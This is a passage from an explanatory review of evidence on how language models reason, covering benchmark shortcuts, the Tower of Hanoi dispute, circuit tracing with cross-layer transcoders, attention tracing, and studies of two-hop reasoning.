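A model can also exploit a shortcut, a regularity in the questions that yields the right answer without the intended procedure. Researchers can find shortcuts by withholding information that the procedure needs. For example, an older benchmark tests inference between pairs of sentences, with three possible answers. Habibi and colleagues recount that a model in a 2018 study saw only the second sentence of each pair, so it could not compare the two, yet it got 67% right, compared with about a third for guessing.

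Habibi and colleagues constructed an example using database queries. The model must turn a request such as "Pull up url from safekeeping copy" into a query for the column "website" in the table "backup", and only a description of the database identifies these as the right names. The researchers trained two copies of a small model, one with the descriptions and one without. The copy without descriptions still gave 93.5% of the table and column names correctly on new requests, presumably because it had learned which names were common in the data.

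A stricter measure did reveal part of this failure, so their conclusion that accuracy can't reveal it goes too far. The copy trained without descriptions got the entire query right 72.1% of the time, while the other copy did so 94.0% of the time with descriptions and 0% without them. The drop shows that the second copy depended on the descriptions, but not how it used them.

ConceptARC tests whether a solver can pick up an abstract idea from a few examples. Each of its 480 tasks shows some coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The tasks cover 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reported that GPT-4 did much worse than people. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*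 (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's o3 answered 77% of the tasks correctly when it received the grids as text, compared with 73% for people.

Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule behind each answer, and judged whether it captured the intended idea. In one task, the right rule is to output the colour in the middle. The text version used digits to stand for colours, and Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the digits that occur least often, sorting them, and returning the second smallest. This rule fits every example and produces the correct output, even though the digits were assigned to colours arbitrarily.

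For o3 with access to programming tools, about 27% of correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule. The share was also about 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4, and about 7% for humans, or 9% excluding the many human rules that were too unclear to classify. The comparison with humans isn't quite fair, because they saw pictures and had no digits to sort. Still, designers who measured the grasp of a concept by counting correct grids would have overestimated it.

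The models' written rules matched the accompanying grids in more than 90% of the cases that the team examined, but a model can write a rule that matches its answer without having used that rule to produce it. When the team ran the same 48 test cases three times, each model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only slightly more than half of them, so a model may not have a single procedure for a given puzzle.

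### Logical answers from copying

Base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, can give logical answers by an even simpler method. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) describes two known circuits that could produce them. One favours a name that has appeared only once, so the model continues "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to" with "Mary". The other, an induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies the word that followed it. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in the text, a new "Harry" leads to "Potter".

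Suppose a model with only these two circuits receives the prompt "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore,". The first circuit selects "Sam" and the second adds "made dinner". The conclusion is valid, but nothing in the computation corresponds to the word "if". If we change the second sentence to "Sam made dinner", the same circuits produce "Ann had lunch", which doesn't follow because Sam may have made dinner even if Ann didn't have lunch.

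Chan and colleagues tested 13 base models on 7,600 prompts of each form. Most models gave the copied conclusion for most prompts of both forms. If a battery had contained only the valid form, their answers would have looked like logical inference.

These results don't establish that the models were copying. Chan and colleagues compared outputs and didn't look for the two circuits inside the models they tested. A model that read "if" as "if and only if", as people often do, would produce the same pattern. The paper discusses but didn't test a prompt that could help distinguish the two explanations: "Either Ann had lunch, or Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore,". Copying would again produce "Ann had lunch", but misreading "if" wouldn't explain that answer because the prompt doesn't contain the word.

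Chan and colleagues argue more broadly that we shouldn't judge base models by whether they reason correctly, because these models are trained to produce likely text, and likely text includes mistakes. Textbooks, for instance, print wrong answers in order to explain them. One objection is that developers now blur the boundary between base and instruction-following models by mixing many worked questions and instructions into the data for base models. Chan and colleagues grant this, but reply that only the later training deliberately selects correct answers. This matters for the study of circuits because a mechanism found in a base model may not be the one its instruction-following successor uses. They list several studies of reasoning circuits that examined only base models.

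### Scores that are too harsh

A low score can be equally misleading, because a model may have the right procedure and fail at something else. When Beger and colleagues showed the ConceptARC grids as images, o3 produced the right grid for 29% of tasks, even with programming tools, but stated the intended rule for 40%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 6% and 24%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, which has little to do with the concept the task was meant to test.

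The best-known dispute over low scores concerns *The Illusion of Thinking*, by researchers at Apple. They gave models puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks (31 moves). The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and beyond that point their accuracy dropped to almost zero. Near the collapse, the models also wrote less reasoning before answering, although they had room for more. Supplying the solution algorithm in the prompt made almost no difference. The researchers concluded that the models had not acquired problem-solving abilities that generalise.

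*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the original researchers mistook limits on output length for limits on reasoning, and that they had not checked that every puzzle had a solution. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The puzzle has no solution when there are six or more pairs and the boat holds three people.

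In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that most failures had occurred at much smaller sizes. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, far short of any length limit. Most models also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. These replies answer both objections fairly well, at least for the remaining puzzles.

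These results don't show that the models lacked the right procedure, because small errors add up. A solver that follows a correct procedure but gets each move wrong with probability 1% will complete 31 moves 73% of the time, 255 moves 8% of the time, and the 1,023 moves needed for ten disks almost never, which also looks like a collapse. But a constant error rate can't be the full explanation, because the first error would then come at about the same move whatever the number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. The collapse also persisted when the team removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of words. So the models did not carry out one procedure equally well at every size, but we can't tell from these results whether they used a different procedure for large puzzles or the same one less reliably.

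The critics suggest asking for solutions in other forms, such as a program that prints the moves, because a model can know an algorithm and still fail to write out a thousand moves. Shojaee and colleagues object that such programs are probably in the training data, so a model could pass by reproducing one from memory.

In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called the study's results wrong. He attributed them to a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. The essay contains no new puzzle results to support this, and Bubeck said it would be interesting to revisit the experiments. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University agrees in the same essay that newer models seem to get further, but thinks that most of the time they probably haven't learned the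 algorithm. Better scores on longer puzzles would support Bubeck's claim that the old failure has gone, but wouldn't show whether the models had learned the algorithm.

Kambhampati also told Quanta Magazine that one reason the best reasoning models work is that ordinary software often guides and checks their outputs. In tests by Beger and colleagues, o3 solved about 6% of the ConceptARC tasks from images without programming tools and 29% with them. The models often used the tools to run computer-vision software on the images. When they did, part of the procedure took place outside the network, so a search of their activations would not find it.

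### What better questions can add

A good tester chooses questions for which the likely procedures give different answers. The single sum 45 + 57 exposes the faulty carrying rule, which 20 random sums miss about 40% of the time. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) has a category for robustness problems, in which a model appears to perform adequately but becomes unreliable after minor changes to the task. Such changes are useful because they usually wouldn't affect a model that used the intended procedure.

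Renaming the symbols is one such change. Beger and colleagues replaced the digits in the text version of the ARC puzzles with signs such as "!" and "?", and gave both versions to GPT-5.2. On ARC-AGI-1, its accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, it fell from about 23% to between 13% and 17%. The choice of signs shouldn't affect a solver who thinks in colours and shapes. The researchers, who call the experiment preliminary, suspect that the model has adapted too closely to the usual digits, perhaps by using their numerical order. But unfamiliar signs may also make a grid harder to read, so the model could find the right rule but misapply it. The model still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with the new signs, so it did not rely entirely on the digits.

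Changing the rules makes the test more demanding. For example, we could ask for 36 + 58 in base nine, where a column overflows at nine instead of ten. Someone who understands carrying gets 6 + 8 = 14, which is one nine and 5 left over, so they write the 5 and carry the 1. The next column is 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, which gives 0 and another carry, so the answer is 105. A model that has memorised decimal sums would answer 94. The right answer would be good evidence against simple recall. A wrong answer would be less informative, since a model could carry correctly in decimal but be unable to adjust the point at which a column overflows.

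Longer problems are harder to answer from memory, as the table of 30-digit sums showed, and a model's mistakes can hint at what it relies on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made around 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, yet its River Crossing solutions went wrong after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few worked examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. If they are right, the errors correspond more closely to gaps in the training data than to the difficulty of the puzzle. The scores that a model gives to each possible answer, where a developer makes them available, reveal still more. The Clock and Pizza networks, for example, always give the same answers but assign different scores.

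Each of these tests can rule out only procedures that someone has thought of, and it can't distinguish between procedures that give the same answers to the new questions. Suppose a future model solves the Tower of Hanoi perfectly at any size. It might work recursively, moving ten disks by first moving the top nine out of the way, which requires first moving the top eight, and so on. Or it might alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed direction and making the only legal move that leaves that disk alone. Both methods produce the shortest solution, which is unique, so their moves are identical. But the recursive method needs a stack of unfinished subgoals, while the alternating method needs only a record of whether the smallest disk moves next. To find out which method the model uses, a researcher would have to look for those subgoals in its activations, and change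 one to see whether the moves change with it.

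## How does circuit tracing work, and how much of the computation does it capture?

Circuit tracing starts with a prompt and the model's answer, and works back to the features that contributed to the answer, whether or not anyone expected them. By contrast, a researcher looking for subgoals inside a model that solves the Tower of Hanoi needs some idea of which activations might hold them, and interchange interventions start with a procedure that someone has already proposed. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed circuit tracing at Anthropic and, in *Circuit Tracing*, applied it to a small 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. The results differ between the two models, so a figure for one may not hold for the other.

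### Training a stand-in for the MLPs

MLPs are the hardest part of a transformer to trace, because most of their neurons are polysemantic (they respond to several unrelated things) and the effect of one input on a neuron depends on all the other inputs. A transcoder is a second network that researchers train to reproduce an MLP's outputs from its inputs. Its units serve as the features, and it has many more of them than the MLP has neurons, but only a few are active at once. A sparse autoencoder, an older tool, also finds features, but it reconstructs activations from themselves, so it doesn't show how the MLP gets from its input to its output.

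Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Let x(l) be the vector that the MLP at layer l reads, and y(l) the vector that it adds to the residual stream. An encoder matrix E(l) computes the activations of the features at that layer:

a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) x(l)).

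JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold, and otherwise sets it to zero. Decoder matrices then reconstruct the MLP's output from the features at that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ(l) = D(1→l) a(1) + D(2→l) a(2) + … + D(l→l) a(l).

Training minimises the sum of two terms. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between ŷ(l) and y(l), added up over all layers. The sparsity penalty, added up over all features i, is

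λ × tanh(c × |dᵢ| × aᵢ),

where aᵢ is the feature's activation and |dᵢ| is the length of its decoder vectors, joined into one. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature costs hardly more than a moderately active one, and the penalty roughly counts active features. The constant λ sets the price of each active feature, and c sets how quickly the penalty levels off. Without the factor |dᵢ|, training could evade the penalty by making activations tiny and decoder vectors huge.

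The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million, with 235 active. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder takes about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, for the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's open Gemma 2 model, and over 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version.

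### From a general stand-in to a single prompt

Researchers build the replacement model by swapping all the MLPs for the transcoder, while the attention layers run as usual. After the first layer, the transcoder's earlier errors alter its inputs, so errors can build up.

To study one prompt, the team therefore builds a more closely fitted version, called the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record how much each attention head attended to each position, the numbers by which the model rescaled its vectors, and the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's reconstruction of it. They then fix the attention patterns and rescaling numbers at their recorded values and add the differences back as constants, which appear in the graph as error nodes.

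On that prompt, the activations and output of the local replacement model now match the original exactly. This match isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way, because the error nodes would compensate for even a bad transcoder by supplying most of the activations.

Freezing the attention patterns also makes the contributions to a feature's input add up, because the only nonlinear step left between two features is the threshold at the receiving feature. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already used this property to find circuits with a single forward and backward pass.

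### A small graph, worked by hand

The nodes of an attribution graph are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate output tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

edge(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the source's activation. The linear weight w(s→t) measures how strongly the source's decoder vectors drive the target's encoder, summed over all routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.

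One of the prompts that Ameisen and colleagues traced is "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the model continues with "basketball". A miniature version of such a graph, with invented numbers, could have these edges:

| Source | Activation | Target | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Michael Jordan" | 2 | "basketball" feature | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| "sport" | 3 | "basketball" feature | 0.2 | 0.6 |
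| Error node | – | "basketball" feature | – | 0.4 |
| "basketball" feature | 4 | output "basketball" | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "sport" | 3 | output "basketball" | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "Michael Jordan" | 2 | output "basketball" | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| "this is a fact" | 1 | output "basketball" | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The edges into the "basketball" feature add up to 4.0. If the feature's threshold is 0.5, this sum exceeds it, so the activation is 4.0. The edges into the output also add up to 4.0, which is the score for "basketball" as the next token.

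To find out how much "Michael Jordan" matters in total, we divide each edge by the sum of the edges into the same target. The feature supplies 0.4/4 = 10% of the output's score directly. It also supplies 3/4 = 75% of the input to the "basketball" feature, which supplies half of the output's score. Its total influence is 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.475. The same calculation gives 0.45 for "sport", 0.05 for the error node and 0.025 for "this is a fact". In a real graph, some edges are negative, so the calculation uses their absolute values. If A is the matrix of these shares, the influence along paths of every length is

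A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

Pruning removes the nodes and edges with the least influence, so the "this is a fact" feature would be removed first. In real graphs, the default settings cut the number of nodes about tenfold and edges about 500-fold, while reducing the explained share of the behaviour by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges can remain.

The researchers then group similar features by hand into supernodes. In a prompt that asks for the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to "digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, and all three drive the same later features, so the researchers treat them as one. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all their cases. The diagrams in the published case studies therefore depend partly on human judgement.

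### What an intervention adds to the graph

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which may not work the same way as the original model. The researchers test whether it does by changing features in the original and measuring the effects.

In the miniature graph, setting "Michael Jordan" to zero would reduce the "basketball" feature from 4 to 1 and the output score from 4.0 to 2.1. Reversing "Michael Jordan" to −2, as the team typically does, would push "basketball" below its threshold and reduce the output score to 1.2. In the real case, suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" group or the "sport" group affected the answer strongly and the other group less. This supports the graph, in which the two groups contribute along parallel paths.

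Some of these confirmations are weak evidence. With attention frozen, suppressing the "Michael Jordan" feature is almost certain to reduce the "basketball" feature, because the experiment adds up the same decoder and encoder weights that determined the edge's value. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the knock-on effects as the real test. In our example, the test would be whether the drop in the "basketball" feature then lowers the model's score for the word "basketball". For the same reason, Lindsey and colleagues, who used the method for their case studies of Haiku, give the most weight to changes in the model's output.

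The researchers also had some freedom in how they ran the experiments. They usually tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. They chose the strength of each intervention partly by trial, and often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values before the output changed much. In the acronym prompt, reversing the features that promote words starting with "DA" had only a minor effect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that such effects are weak because their features capture only part of each mechanism. That is plausible, but forcing a model into a state it may never reach on ordinary text gives weaker evidence about how it normally computes. However, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before measuring the effects, which limits how much they could adjust their explanation to fit the results.

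### How closely the stand-in follows the original

The two 2025 papers report several measures of fidelity, and no single one answers the question:

| Measure | Result | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement model predicts the same next token | about 50% | 18-layer model, largest transcoder |
| Error in reconstructing MLP outputs | 11.5% | 18-layer model, largest transcoder |
| Error in reconstructing MLP outputs | 21.7% | Claude 3.5 Haiku, largest transcoder |
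| Rank correlation between influence in the graph and the effect of removing a feature on later features | 0.72 | 20 prompts |
| Cosine similarity of the two models' responses, one layer after a disturbance | about 0.8 | 18-layer model |
| Prompts that gave "satisfying insight" | about a quarter | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

The 50% figure is for the full replacement model, without the corrections for a particular prompt. To exclude trivial cases, the test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

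The correlation of 0.72 suggests that influence in the graph predicts fairly well which features affect which others in the original model. It may be slightly too high, since some of the pairs are probably close enough together that the experimental setup makes agreement more likely.

Cosine similarity is a stricter check on the whole mechanism. The researchers disturbed both models in the same way and compared the resulting changes in their activations. A cosine similarity of 1 means the changes point in the same direction, while 0.8 means they are about 37 degrees apart. The more detailed results range from about 0.6 to 0.8. The two models still respond similarly after one layer, but the discrepancies compound over later layers, and the sizes of the changes diverge even more than their directions.

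Larger transcoders reconstructed the activations better, but their responses to a disturbance were, if anything, slightly less faithful. Low reconstruction error therefore can't replace tests of mechanism. The loss of faithfulness over many layers is especially problematic for claims about reasoning, because the steps of a procedure may be many layers apart. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their circuits may be accurate at a very coarse level, with much room for improvement at finer levels.

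The last figure in the table is the researchers' judgement about the prompts they tried, and no outside measurement supports it. Lindsey and colleagues stress that their published cases are successes, that the limits of their tools biased which cases they selected, and that even in these cases their explanations capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The cases can show that a mechanism exists in Haiku, but not how often the model uses it.

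### What the graphs leave out

Ameisen and colleagues give examples of prompts on which their method fails. One is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", but it can't explain why the model attended to that word rather than another, because it takes the attention patterns as given. Older work on tiny attention-only models had explained such copying, so the team calls this a kind of regression. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) notes that other attempts to build circuits from features had also treated attention as a constant.

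A circuit-tracing graph can leave out the step that a question tests. In one example, Haiku has to say when World War II ended, and the options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. According to the graph, the model answers "B" because of features that are active after the "(B)" in the question. The graph doesn't show how the model chose among the three years. The interventions don't reveal this either, because they freeze attention and so exclude any effect that works by changing where the model attends.

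Error nodes can also hide the crucial part of the computation, because they have no inputs and tracing therefore stops at them. This happens most often on text unlike the transcoder's training data.

Graphs also show only active features, although the answer can depend on a feature being inactive. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, and features for well-known people suppress them. When someone asks about Michael Jordan, the suppressed features don't appear in the graph, so it doesn't show why the model answered. The researchers found this mechanism by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". Researchers have to guess which comparison will be revealing, because there are tens of millions of inactive features, too many to inspect.

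The features may be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, as a true "say during" feature would be. They found none, and the features became more specific as the transcoder grew. This problem, called feature splitting, makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism, because the same step may involve different features in each. In a related problem, called absorption, a specific feature takes over some cases of a general one, so a general feature for American cities might not respond to New York.

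Finally, a transcoder can reach the right activations in the wrong way. Ameisen and colleagues compared the cross-layer transcoder with a simpler per-layer design, which has a separate transcoder for each layer, on the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The per-layer graph contained a path of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. It also showed "Copenhagen" features activating a "Denmark" feature, after which the two kinds reinforced each other over several layers. In the cross-layer graph, features in the first layer replaced the path, and the mutual reinforcement disappeared. The cross-layer graph is much easier to read. But if the original model does build up "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" together, that graph gets the order and dependencies of the steps wrong, even though the activations are right.

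A procedure also has to work for more than one prompt. The weights between features don't depend on the prompt, so they could reveal a general circuit, but features that are never active together can have large weights between them by accident. In the 18-layer model, many of the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games seemed unrelated to games. Ameisen and colleagues got more sensible connections by scaling each weight by how often and how strongly the two features were active together. However, this scaling can also turn very small weights into important ones, and it handles suppression badly, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is never active at the same time. The team had more success when it restricted the analysis to the features involved in two-digit addition.

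### Tracing attention

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled much of the largest gap four months later. Before an attention head distributes its attention, it gives each earlier position a score

score = qᵀ W k,

where q is the residual stream at the current position, k is the residual stream at the earlier one, and W is a matrix that belongs to the head. If we write q and k as sums of features, the score splits into one term for each pair of features, plus terms for biases and reconstruction errors. With two features on each side, there are four pairs.

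For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". One strong term in the attention score pairs "Mary" at the current position with "token after Mary" at the earlier "Sue". Another pairs features for the name of an aunt or uncle at both positions. The two cross terms are weak, so the two pairings contribute separately to the head's attention to "Sue".

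The researchers also needed to know which attention heads carry each edge of the graph. The number of possible routes through successive heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. They therefore used sparse autoencoders to extract features from the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge spans only one layer and its attention part is a sum over that layer's heads. This loses the main advantage of transcoders, which is that the effects of features through the MLPs are linear.

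In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, one group of attention heads marks the first "Sally" as the name of an aunt, because it follows a title. When the second "Aunt" appears, other heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles, so they attend to "Sally". To test this, the researchers altered the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only where the chosen heads compute their attention scores. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The researchers had to apply the change to between 3% and 10% of the model's heads, perhaps because other heads take over when some stop attending to "Sally".

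In the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads respond to "correct answer" features on the text of option B. Weakening these features there and adding them to another option changed the answer. This explains how the model finds the option it has marked as correct, but the step that matters most for reasoning, working out that 1945 is correct, remains unexplained because error nodes prevent it from being traced.

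In another of Kamath and colleagues' cases, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some attention heads respond when the colour and the fruit fit together, and others when they don't. The researchers found no clear evidence that Haiku recalls the banana's colour and compares it with the one in the question. When they replaced "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads, the answer changed to "No". The same heads also seemed to distinguish correct from incorrect sums. Haiku may therefore use different procedures to check a given answer and to produce one. If so, we could learn little from its results on true-or-false questions about how it handles open ones. The researchers describe this conclusion as preliminary.

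Some attention remains hard to explain. Positions compete for a head's attention, so fully explaining why it attends to one position would also require explaining why it doesn't attend to the others. Researchers still have to look for these reasons by hand. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced an interactive tool for studying what individual heads do.

### Replications and newer replacement models

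The interpretability company Goodfire independently repeated the method on GPT-2 small. Its *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a transcoder with about 590,000 features, of which an average of 79 were active per token. The transcoder reproduced 59% of next tokens. Goodfire tested it on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) had already identified neurons in GPT-2 small that favour years after the given one and suppress years before it.

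The transcoder found features related to comparing numbers, but many did not work like those neurons. The most influential one for the answer "18" favoured high years, especially above 60, regardless of the year in the prompt, so it would support "62" even after 1790. Another had an effect only when the given year was between 1706 and 1714. The replication therefore confirms that outsiders can train transcoders and find interpretable features, but not that the features divide the computation as the model does. Part of the difference may come from the analysis, which selected the features using a single prompt and measured each one in isolation.

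Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, used a program to group features instead of grouping them by hand. The program measures how active each feature in a graph is on a few related prompts, then applies fixed rules to group the features by the words on which they are most active. Birardi and Paulo tested the groups on Gemma-2-2B by suppressing those for one item and amplifying those for another. For questions about the capital of the state containing a given city, this changed the answer to the intended capital in 72.8% of 2,450 pairs, compared with 0.7% for randomly chosen features from the same layers. The rate was 77.8% (0% for random features) for questions about who wrote the book in which a character appears, but only 18.9% (1.1% for random features) for questions about painters' first names.

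These experiments left attention free to change, so direct effects weren't guaranteed in advance, whereas in Anthropic's experiments they nearly are. However, a pair counted as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, and the program tried other amplification strengths when the default of 20 failed. The random features had the same advantages, so the comparison is fair, but the 72.8% doesn't measure how the model responds to a single intervention fixed in advance.

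Work on the transcoders themselves has brought smaller gains. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) distributes a fixed number of active features across the layers, varying the split by token. On 100 prompts, 61.7% of the influence on the output could be traced to the prompt through features rather than to error nodes, about 4 percentage points more than with a separate transcoder for each layer and the same number of active features. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides software for training cross-layer transcoders and building graphs, and *DifFRACT* (2026) applies transcoders to image-generation models.

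Errors also build up across layers in vision models. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image classifier performed almost as well as before when transcoders replaced only its late MLPs, but worse when they replaced every MLP at every position. Barez and colleagues list how fidelity changes in much larger language models as an open question.

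Another approach is to train models that are easier to trace from the start. In a weight-sparse transformer, training sets nearly all the weights to zero, so each neuron receives input from only a few others and the circuits for particular tasks become much smaller. Researchers can then analyse the model itself instead of a stand-in that might use a different mechanism. But sparser models perform worse at a given size and take far more computing power to train. They are also hard to keep interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, while even GPT-2 small has more than 100 million.

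## Does a model take the intermediate steps of an inference internally?

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might link Dallas directly to Austin because the two appear together so often in its training data. To find out which, we have to check whether the model represents Texas internally and whether its answer depends on that representation.

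### The Texas step and the shortcut beside it

In the attribution graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which makes the model more likely to name a capital. The Texas features and the capital features together activate a "say Austin" group.

The researchers checked this in Haiku itself by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals instead. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. As in the other case studies of Haiku, the changes in the model's answer are better evidence than the changes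 in other features.

They then traced the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". We would not expect this if Haiku had simply memorised "Austin" as the ending of the sentence. The researchers made similar swaps with other places, and sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly when the place was not a US state.

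Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku performs genuine two-step reasoning here, but that a shortcut exists alongside it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the route through Texas adds 3 points to the score for "Austin", the shortcut adds 2, and nothing supports "Sacramento". If we replace Texas with California at the same strength, "Sacramento" gets 3 points and "Austin" keeps 2, so the model answers "Sacramento". But if we only remove Texas, the model still answers "Austin", which has 2 points from the shortcut. The swap changes the answer even though the model would have answered correctly without the Texas step.

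Suppressing the features below zero, as the researchers did, doesn't settle the question either. If we reverse the Texas features in the example, the route through Texas subtracts 3 points from "Austin", leaving it at −1. The model may then lose the right answer even though the shortcut alone would have produced it.

The Dallas case provides most of the evidence for a causally used intermediate value, but it doesn't establish the stronger claim that Haiku follows the whole two-step procedure. In that procedure, Dallas can affect the answer only through the state, but Haiku also uses a shortcut from Dallas to the answer. It is therefore too strong to say that Haiku answers by reasoning in two steps, even for this one prompt. It is more accurate to say that a two-step computation and a more direct association both contribute to the answer.

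One published success also can't show how often Haiku does this, especially with cities as well known as Dallas and Austin. The researchers would need many questions, chosen before anyone looked inside the model, and a count of how often the intermediate step affected the answer to support a claim about a capacity. Birardi and Paulo's swaps come closer to this because they covered thousands of pairs of such questions, but they were done in a different model, Gemma-2-2B.

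### Two-hop questions in the models of 2024

Researchers call a question that combines two facts a two-hop question, and the unstated item linking them, such as Texas, the bridge entity. Two studies from 2024 examined many of these questions in models that are now several generations old.

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types. One prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. To test the first hop, they changed the prompt, for example by replacing "Superstition" with "Thriller", and checked whether the model's activations favoured Stevie Wonder's name more strongly with the original wording. To test the second hop, they intervened to strengthen this recall and checked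 whether the model's prediction moved closer to its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is".

The first effect appeared in about 70% of cases and the second in 60%. Both appeared in about 40%, which is more than the 25% expected from two coin tosses but close to the 42% expected if effects with these rates were unrelated, so on average the two hops don't seem to go together. Results varied widely by question type. For up to 23% of types, the evidence for both hops was strong, and both effects appeared in more than 80% of cases. Larger models did better on the first hop but not on the second.

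A model may also reach the right answer through a shortcut. For example, a question might ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, because she was born in 1984, when Los Angeles hosted the Games. But a model might give this answer because Johansson is American. A test without shortcuts has to exclude such questions.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) screened a set of 82,020 questions for shortcuts. One question was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", with John Lennon as the bridge entity. They discarded it for any model that answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of Imagine is" or "The spouse of the performer is". This excludes answers based on an association with only part of the question, but a model that had memorised the complete question would still pass.

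The team then looked for the bridge entity and the answer inside six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They used Patchscopes, a method that copies a hidden state into another prompt designed to make the model describe what the state represents. On questions the models answered correctly, the team could decode the bridge entity at the end of "Imagine" in 46% to 75% of cases, depending on the model, and the answer at the end of the prompt in 71% to 86%. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 7.7 on average and the answer at layer 16.9, which is the order a two-step procedure would produce.

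The bridge entity was often also present when the model answered incorrectly. In LLaMA 3 8B, it was decodable in 46% of both the correct and the incorrect cases, but it appeared around layer 9 in the correct ones and layer 12 in the incorrect ones. Biran and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes works out the bridge entity too late, when the remaining layers no longer contain the second fact. The delay appeared in four of the six models and was small in some.

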